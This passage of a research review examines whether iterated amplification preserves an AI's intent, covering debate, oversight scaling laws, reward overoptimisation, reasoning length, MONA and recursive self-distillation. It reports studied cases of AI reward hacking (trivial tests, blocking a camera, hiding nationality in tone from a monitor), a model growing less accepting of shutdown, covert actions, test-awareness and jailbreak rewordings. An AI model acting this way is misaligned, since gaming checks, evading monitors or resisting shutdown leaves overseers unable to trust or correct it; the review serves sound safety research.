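Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews. With two levels of argument, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones, which is 69% correct. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The positive result is weak because Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the results, three other settings gave between 55% and 67%, and the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

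The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims said that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic view of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation could show that the review never linked the two subclaims. In another case, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a film was about high-school students. The characters were adults, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through the review, not from any short quotation.

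These tests are weaker evidence against Christiano's loop than their slowness suggests. The loop never has to build a complete tree, because the trained network answers the subquestions directly. A twelvefold delay at one level therefore doesn't multiply over many levels. The missing context is a more serious problem. If a judge can't see that a step depends on something elsewhere, further training on that judge's decisions won't correct the mistake. Better instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words might have helped, but Ought hadn't tried them. Ought ended this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that initially helped people make forecasts.

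### When the division is fixed in advance

Some tasks can be divided in an obvious way. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided the task of summarising entire novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into short sections. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each section, then summarised groups of these summaries, until one summary covered the book. Three levels of summaries were enough for books of several hundred thousand words.

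People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and training rewarded the model for producing the kind they preferred. They could do this quickly because they judged one short piece of the task at a time. Having someone read a whole book for each example would have cost more than 50 times as much. A person could also trace a suspicious fact in the final summary back through the tree to the original passage.

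People who had read the books judged about 5% of the finished summaries to be as good as human-written ones. Many of the rest left out important details or missed the broader context. In its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir, the version trained only to imitate people spent two sentences on a woman with cancer and none on the election he won. Its summary of each section may have been reasonable, but someone working on a single section can't know what will matter to the whole book.

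The order of the work makes this worse, because the model saw summaries of earlier passages when it summarised a new one, but not of later ones. A remark in chapter 2 may become important only in chapter 30, and by then the summary of chapter 2 may have dropped it. If each of four levels of summary keeps such a remark 80% of the time, the remark reaches the final summary only 41% of the time. Christiano's original scheme lets an overseer return to the text with new questions, which would avoid some of these losses. The book experiment shows that people can usefully supervise parts of a task they haven't seen as a whole, but it doesn't test whether they can find a good division themselves.

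A longer chain of steps can be much more reliable than this example suggests if each step has one right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER used separate calls to a language model to choose each move, and it made no mistakes.

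It achieved this by voting. For each move, it kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead. If each call is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and all wrong calls give the same answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3+(1-p)^3}$$

A majority vote among copies, which Christiano calls reliability amplification, can greatly reduce mistakes. At $p = 0.998$, a system without voting would make about 2,100 mistakes in a million moves. With voting, the chance of even one mistake in the entire task is below 1%.

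But voting still fails when the copies share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few moves needed many more votes than others, and took this as a sign of correlated errors. They reduced the problem by discarding responses with warning signs.

MAKER's designers knew in advance what every step had to be. A simple rule determines the next move, and a program can check the whole solution. The success therefore shows that length alone doesn't make this kind of system fail. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a transit plan is fair, and copies of a model that share a mistaken idea of fairness would all vote for the same mistake.

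### When models do the dividing

For Christiano's loop to become much more capable than a person, networks would eventually have to help decide how to divide tasks. An early Ought system from 2019, based on the language model GPT-2, divided factual questions into web searches and combined the results, but it answered only about 30% of the questions correctly. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) developed a method at Ought in which people inspect a language-model program, find the part that fails, and divide that part further. This raised accuracy at describing the placebos used in medical trials from 25% to 65%. The division improved because people could compare the program's answers with correct ones.

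Newer models can divide some work without being shown how. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave a model a long text as a file that it could search and split with code. The model decided which pieces to examine and called copies of itself to read them. It could handle texts up to about a hundred times longer than its normal limit, and it clearly outperformed the same model reading directly, even on some shorter texts. This supports the assumption that coordinated copies can do better than one working alone.

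The researchers, though, measured success on tests with known answers rather than by whether a person could follow and judge how the work was divided. Training a model to divide work well on such tests could produce divisions that work for reasons people don't understand. People could still check the final result against the known answer, but most of the questions Christiano has in mind have no known answer.

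In Simonds and Yoshiyama's *LADDER* (2025), a model wrote progressively easier versions of a difficult integral and learned to solve the easy ones first. A numerical calculation checked each solution. A model with 3 billion parameters went from 1% to 82% correct on undergraduate integration problems. Its progress depended on this outside check, even though it wrote its own practice problems.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

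Even when work is divided well, a person may not be able to judge the result. Beth Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem while studying *debate*, a related method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. The hope was that an honest debater could always point to the faulty step in a false argument, so the person would need to understand only that step.

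In *Debate Update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the "obfuscated arguments problem". Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. Each step on its own is 99% likely to be right, so a judge will probably accept whichever one they examine. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to show where the argument fails. A dishonest debater can produce such arguments without knowing where the flaw is.

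For example, suppose someone claims that the number RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and its square root, and repeatedly divides this range in half to support the claim. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so the claim is false. But to find the false part, an opponent would have to choose the half that contains the factor about a thousand times in a row, which amounts to factoring the number. An opponent who guesses will almost certainly challenge a part that is true.

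Here the judge could rely on the fast test. In many other cases, the honest system's best evidence might be a trained sense that the conclusion is wrong, which it can't turn into an argument. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't solve the problem, since many true conclusions also have long arguments.

The same difficulty can arise in amplification. A person who checks a copy's reasoning step by step may approve every step and still accept a false conclusion. If training rewards answers that the person approves, it can favour such arguments even if the network doesn't intend to deceive. So the person must be able to judge every step, and their small uncertainties about many steps must still allow a reliable judgement of the whole.

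### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. A second system, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

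In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is, it can't reliably show that this estimate is wrong for any particular step. If the steps count as independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The estimator therefore doesn't have to solve a harder problem than the prover did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

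The most demanding of these assumptions is *stability*. A true claim must have an argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Otherwise, an honest prover could lose the debate too. If a bridge fails when any one of its 100 parts fails, the argument that it is safe is unstable, because lowering each part's chance of holding from 100% to 99% would make the bridge unsafe. An argument is stable if its conclusion needs only most of 100 independent measurements to be right.

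It is unclear how many important claims have stable arguments, or whether a trained prover would find them. The method also depends on people judging the simplest claims correctly, and on training that makes both systems play close to their best. The result is a mathematical guarantee, not an experiment with trained models. It removes one general reason to think that obfuscation must succeed, but it doesn't help with the film-review judges, who misjudged short arguments in front of them.

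### Each generation supervising the next

If people can supervise the first system adequately, they might use it to supervise a stronger one, which would supervise the next. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues model each step in such a chain as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Each player's Elo rating for that game rises with its general ability between a lower and an upper limit.

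A chain divides a large difference in ability into smaller ones, but every link has to hold. For example, suppose an overseer as capable as its opponent would have a 400-point advantage, and every point of difference in general ability reduces this by one point. If $n$ equal links cover a total difference of 400 points, the chance that all of them hold is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{-(400-400/n)/400}}\right)^n$$

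The chance that the whole chain succeeds is 50% with one link, 58% with two, 56% with three and 31% with ten. Smaller steps make each link less likely to fail, but a longer chain has more links that can fail. The best number of links depends on how quickly the overseer's advantage shrinks, and Engels and colleagues work out when a chain helps and how long it should be.

They then estimated the ratings of real language models in four games. When the model being overseen was 400 points stronger in general ability than its overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% in a game where one model hides a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The chances fell further for stronger systems. A chain of oversight with these success rates would be much too unreliable for a system that could cause a disaster if oversight failed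 once.

The games are simplified, and the results extrapolate from a fitted model to conditions that may differ from real deployment. The overseer in the games is also weaker than the system it supervises, whereas Christiano's plan keeps the overseer stronger. AlphaGo Zero's search plays better than its network alone. If researchers let the overseer divide its work, the games could help show whether many copies of a language model give a person anything like that advantage in detecting deception.

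AI systems can also take part in the chain as researchers, by looking for ways to make other systems safer. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. AI could plausibly take over this kind of work first, because people can often measure whether a known failure still occurs. But Gillen's warning applies here too, since a good score may only mean that the model has stopped showing the fault. For a failure that nobody has yet described, people would have to judge the automated researcher's reasoning, and they would again face missing context and obfuscated arguments.

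## Does thinking longer keep an agent's intent?

A team of copies can divide its work sensibly and still pursue something its overseer doesn't want. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano rejected tree search towards a simple goal but thought that letting a nearly aligned policy think longer might preserve its intent. Both claims are about the improvement step, which comes before any copying.

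### How search exploits a learned score

Suppose 0.1% of the answers a policy writes are worthless, but the network that scores them ranks these above all others. It scores every other answer correctly. A system that writes $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep a worthless answer whenever it has written at least one. The probability of this is $1-0.999^n$, which is about 1% for 10 answers, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. With enough search, the policy's rare mistake becomes the usual result, even though the policy hasn't changed. In Go, the results of finished games eventually correct such overestimates, but an open-ended task may never expose them.

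Keeping the best of several answers is called *best-of-n sampling*. It is the simplest form of search, and the KL divergence gives an exact measure of how far it moves a policy. If an answer scores higher than a share $u$ of the policy's answers, best-of-n makes it $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n keeps. For those answers the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

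$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 answers this is 1.84, and for 10,000 it is only 8.21.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true quality of the answers as $n$ grows. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller *reward models* learned to predict its preferences. The researchers then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and checked them against the gold model. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

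$$R = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 0.00 |

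Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread as the quality, an answer that scores 3 above average is on average 1.5 better. Searching harder then improves answers by half as much as it raises their scores, but it still improves them. For quality to fall, the score has to become a worse guide to quality among the unusual answers that search finds. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model still favours length when answers are far too long.

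Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. New feedback should also help. For reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. They calculated that training a new reward model at each of $k$ equal stages would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final score. The new feedback would correct a learned score roughly as finished games correct AlphaGo Zero's value function. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

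The experiment treated the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it couldn't capture flaws in human judgement. In practice, people sometimes prefer answers that only seem to do what they want.

### How much feedback a search needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the average gain is at most

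$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Beyond a certain point, only more feedback can raise this limit, and it does so slowly. If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), the limit is a gain of 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much feedback raises it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted, and the fit was only slightly worse when added noise had changed about a third of the preference labels. But they used the gold scores to find the best number of answers, and a developer deciding when to stop the search doesn't have a perfect score.

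More elaborate searches have the same weakness. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the ones that score best at each step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as beam search with only one step, and argues that wider searches can do worse because they select candidates whose scores are too high. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), learned scorers of reasoning steps still perform worse than perfect checkers.

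Several remedies limit the search instead of improving the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which searching harder must eventually reduce quality, and adjusts the strength of the search to stop near the point where quality peaks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a second network to detect unfamiliar answers and penalises them. On school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n first improved and then got worse as the number of answers grew, while the version with the penalty kept improving. Such a penalty works when unfamiliar answers are usually bad, so it would be less suitable for research, where the best idea may be unlike anything in the training data.

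All of this supports Christiano's rejection of search towards a simple goal. It also shows that moderate search can be useful even when the score is imperfect.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

An agent can think longer without an explicit score. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and researchers can vary how much it writes. Varying this length is the nearest available test of Christiano's second suggestion. The test is imperfect because models such as R1 learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, so their reasoning already reflects an outside score.

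The most encouraging early results came from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems and told them to ignore a passage written by an attacker, who might be trying to make the model answer 42, for example. Most attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned longer, and many success rates fell towards zero. Longer reasoning also usually stopped instructions hidden in web pages from working. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

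Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried each level on 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

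Extra reasoning made no clear difference when the rules were ambiguous. An attacking program could reword a harmful request so that its purpose was no longer obvious, and it usually got useful information within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues think the reworded requests often didn't break the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a law more reliably with more time but doesn't improve the law by doing so. Christiano wanted to avoid writing down what people want, so an agent in his loop would often have no written rules to apply.

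These experiments test refusals and instruction-following, so they don't show what the models would try to do when nobody was attacking them. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning made smaller open models, including versions of R1 and Qwen3, more robust, but made them less robust if attackers could access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. This resembles Christiano's condition that the first policy be close enough to aligned, although the finding is about resistance to attack.

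*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) provides evidence about the stability of models' answers, not about whose goals the models serve, although the "alignment collapse" it describes appears to contradict the trend. The paper tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6, and reports that the collapse gets worse with deeper reasoning. The models became more accurate on ordinary questions, including logic problems, but more vulnerable when the researchers disturbed the input.

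### When longer reasoning makes behaviour worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In one task, models had to count an apple and an orange in a text that also contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. With five distracting statements in the text, R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models reach the right answer and then reason their way to a wrong one.

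Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which were plausible but much weaker predictors. Giving it sixteen examples of real students largely prevented this. An overseer's corrections might similarly keep an agent from losing sight of what people want as it reasons longer, though Gema and colleagues didn't test that.

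They also tested something closer to intent, which was whether a model accepts being switched off. In one question, they told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and would unplug it, and asked whether it was okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of such questions on which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for R1. On most of the other safety questions, the nine models showed no clear trend.

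Sonnet 4's short answers tended to deny having any preference about continuing to operate. Its long answers described a reluctance to stop, but often questioned whether the feeling was real. Longer reasoning may have revealed an existing preference, or it may have led the model to write more introspectively. Either way, an overseer who saw only the short answers would have misjudged what the model would say after more thought. This is weaker evidence than behavior would be, because no model had a chance to resist being switched off.

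### Honesty after reflection

The 2026 work most directly relevant to intent is Google DeepMind's *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on realistic moral choices where honesty had a downside. Reasoning consistently made the models more honest, across several model families and sizes. People tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, so the models hadn't simply copied that tendency.

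The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect, since it often poorly predicted what the model finally did. Yuan and colleagues also found that rewording the question, drawing another answer or adding noise to the network's internal activity was more likely to overturn a deceptive answer than an honest one. They suggest that writing out a deliberation moves the model through many internal states, and that the model usually ends in the more stable, honest one.

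If this explanation is right, thinking longer strengthens whatever disposition training has made most stable. This helps if a model's defaults are honest, but it could make a model with dishonest defaults more reliably dishonest, and Yuan and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect reflection to correct this. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) supports a similar view. It reports that longer reasoning brings a model's answers closer to those that would maximise a target value function, with diminishing returns. This helps people only if the value function describes what they want.

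*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares the reasoning and answers of Qwen versions that were trained on different proportions of harmful data and asked about their self-interest. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. In the version trained only on harmful data, when the reasoning and answer disagreed, the reasoning was usually aligned and the answer misaligned. This comparison was exploratory, and it used a classifier that the researchers had validated only on answers. But together with Yuan and colleagues' finding, it suggests that an overseer who approves of the reasoning can't assume that the answer will follow from it.

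Longer reasoning doesn't make models consistent either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors into bias, which pushes answers in the same wrong direction, and variance, which scatters them. A model that steadily pursued a different goal would show bias. The paper finds that reasoning models still show a lot of variance. Some of their failures therefore look more like confusion than a competing intent, although confused behaviour can also do harm.

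### One step at a time

A developer can also let a policy optimise, but only over a short distance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the rewards of this step and all later ones:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{j-i}r(s_j,a_j)$$

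MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests earn a reward of 0.90 for the first step and make it possible to earn 1.00 for the second. Thorough tests earn 0.95 and then 0.60. Ordinary training that weights both steps equally favours the easy tests, by 1.90 to 1.55. MONA trains the first step using only that step's reward, so it favours the thorough tests, even if the overseer has never considered that an agent could write easy tests to raise its later reward.

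These numbers are invented, but Farquhar and colleagues saw the same pattern with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests it hadn't seen.

In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality,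 and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

The third was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block its view and score twice. An ordinary agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera, and the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating.

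The approval must not come from observed results. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues calculated it by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision and measuring how well it did. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. MONA's safety therefore depends on the "human prejudgement" that Silver and Sutton criticise. This would be a serious limitation in Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it.

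MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that contains the expected test results. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. The method removes a reason to learn harmful plans but doesn't guarantee good motives, so a model that already has its own goal may still pursue it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward are still adequate.

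An amplified team could have better foresight than one person, which would make MONA less restrictive, but its members might share the agent's blind spots. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a prediction market estimate the value of each action. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why. A team of copies could make the same mistake if its only task were to predict success.

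### Which improvement steps have kept intent?

The evidence for tree search is strong where the score is exactly what people want and real results keep correcting the search's estimates, as in Go. When the score is learned, search is reasonably safe only while it stays close to answers people have judged, and stronger search soon needs far more judgements than people can give. Small experiments provide good evidence that MONA keeps an agent from learning to cheat over several steps, provided that an overseer can judge each step without seeing its outcome.

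The honesty results give some support to the idea that thinking longer keeps an agent's intent, but the support is limited. They come from models that developers had already trained to behave well, and they measure choices in described situations, not conduct over a long project. Sonnet 4's answers about being switched off show that even such a model can become less willing to accept correction as it thinks. Christiano's claim that longer thinking "might" preserve alignment is therefore still about right for a policy that starts out close to aligned, but there is little evidence that it would align one that doesn't. None of these experiments tested his full proposal, in which a person coordinates many copies, or trained the policy on what the longer thinking produced.

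## Does copying the improved policy keep its intent?

A network that copies an amplified team's answers may not adopt the team's aims. Researchers have tested parts of this worry on language models that train on their own improved output, first for a single round and more recently over repeated rounds.

### One round with written rules

*Deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI introduced in December 2024, amounts to one round of improvement and copying. Developers put written safety rules into a reasoning model's prompt, and the model works out how the rules apply to a request. The improvement operator is the model plus these rules and time to think. A second model that can also read the rules grades the results, and developers discard the bad ones. They then distill the rest by training the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so it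 has to learn to recall the rules and reason from them without seeing them. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a grader that has the rules.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported using the method against *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. On 26 tests that differed from the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

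Because the tests were unlike the training, this is good evidence that copying can pass on a general habit as well as particular answers. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. When the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning, the models acted covertly less often, and when they removed them, the models did so more often. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests. The method also relies on rules that people can write down, which Christiano hoped to do without.

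### What refusal rates measure

Most experiments with repeated rounds measure something simpler than covert action. Researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses.

Christiano defines alignment relative to a particular person. Suppose a model that used to refuse starts helping a user plan a cyberattack. It is now doing what the user wants, but no longer what the developer wants. It may have stopped trying to do what the developer wants, or it may no longer recognise the request as one the developer would object to. A model with hidden goals, however, could refuse every harmful request for as long as refusing served those goals. A falling refusal rate is therefore good evidence that training has removed something developers put in, but weak evidence about what the model is now trying to do. A steady rate is even weaker evidence that training has preserved intent.

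Refusals don't track harm exactly either. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent write down strategies from its past work, then asked it for harmful programs with and without these notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose much less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights hadn't changed, so the loop can make an agent refuse less often before any copying takes place.

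### A harmless cue, repeated

In *self-distillation*, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request $x$ together with some extra text $f$, such as an instruction or a piece of feedback, while the student sees only $x$. If $y$ is an answer written by the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the part before word $t$, training reduces

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

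which measures how far the student's probabilities for each next word are from the teacher's. Deliberative alignment does something similar with the safety rules as $f$. In *recursive* self-distillation, the updated student becomes the next teacher, so every round adds the effect of the extra text to a model that has already absorbed it.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tried this with two open models of 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3. They trained on 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely, and used the word "Excellent" as the extra text. They then tested the models on 440 other harmful questions. Phi-4 complied with 26% of these before training and 94% after about 80 updates. Qwen3 went from 31% to 97% after about 120 updates. When the extra text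 was "I like Owls", Phi-4 reached 89%. "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it roughly unchanged.

Adding the word "Excellent" to the original models' prompts didn't make them less safe, since compliance stayed level or fell. The damage came from repeating the training with a changing teacher. When the original model remained the teacher throughout, compliance didn't rise, and ordinary training on the first teacher's 20 answers lowered it slightly. A student with a fixed teacher can at most become the original model with "Excellent" in its prompt, which refuses, but if the teacher changes, the target moves every time the student gets closer to it.

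This loop can only settle on a model whose answers are the same with and without the extra text. A model that refuses everything meets this condition, as does one that helps with everything, and the procedure does not favor either.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first words of an answer and that the loop amplifies the shift. The trained models did differ from the originals mostly in the first few words of their answers. Earlier research had found that safety training works largely by changing how answers begin, so a model that no longer opens with a refusal may go on to help. If so, the loop broke a shallow habit, and the result reveals little about deeper motives. The result still counts against copying, because developers were relying on that habit.

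The effect was stronger in larger models. Within the Qwen3 family, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to extra text in a prompt, which gives the loop more to amplify. Scores on school mathematics and on following instructions stayed about the same, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

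The 94% and 97% figures are less alarming in context. The researchers discarded versions of each model that produced broken text, then reported the remaining version that scored highest for harmful answers on a separate set of questions. The figures are therefore close to the worst points of the runs, and with more training the models eventually produced nonsense. "Excellent" also raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57%, when the student wrote the training answers itself and the teacher only supplied probabilities.

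The choice of requests also mattered. In preliminary trials, randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect. Other harmless requests raised compliance to 83% in Qwen3 and 70% in Phi-4, but they were selected by calculating which ones would push the model towards answers from an already misaligned version, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A mixture of harmless and harmful requests is more plausible. With only 5 harmful requests among the 20, compliance still reached 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4. When the student wrote the answers instead, the same mixture made Qwen3 safer, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

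In another version, a second model played a friendly user who commented on each answer. It was told to accept refusals and at first praised them, yet Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 55%. But the second model was also told to be positive about whatever it received, so it kept praising the answers after they became harmful. Christiano's overseer is supposed to object to harmful answers. A person who read the answers every round would have seen detailed plans for cyberattacks in place of the earlier refusals, and could have stopped the process. The experiment shows what happens when nobody corrects a visible fault, but it doesn't test whether a careful overseer can keep up with faults that are harder to see.

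### When traits grow and when they fade

A much broader set of experiments had less worrying results. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that most loops in which models imitate their predecessors are roughly idempotent, meaning that further rounds change little.

The researchers first gave a model one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a habit of recommending risky investments, which they used as their example of misalignment. Each model then generated training data for the next. An automated judge scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model.

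When models learned from whole documents written by their predecessors, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%), and only two of those 12 involved the misalignment trait. In the other 258 runs, traits faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, a mystical, effusive style lasted for 20 rounds without getting stronger. Growth also depended on trivial details. In one case, the superstitious trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost vanished when it had learned from 26. The researchers also repeated the runs in which models had imitated answers and traits had grown. When they retrained the first model with a new random seed, traits grew again in 1 of 170 repeats.

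Preference training gave a very different result. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always like the newest version better. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the superstitious and mystical traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the misalignment trait barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, most of this growth disappeared.

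A comparison of all the loops shows that carrying weights forward is only part of the reason for the growth.

| What the model learns | Where each round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate its predecessor's documents | Original model | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| To imitate its own documents | Previous round | No growth |
| To imitate hopeless answers | Original model | Growth in 20 of 30 repeats of runs that had shown it |
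| To imitate hopeless answers | Previous round | Growth in 16 of 30 such repeats |
| To prefer the latest model's answers to the original's | Original model | Little or no growth |
| To prefer the latest model's answers to the original's | Previous round | Reliable growth in some traits |
| To match the original model with a cue (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Previous update | No rise in harmful compliance |
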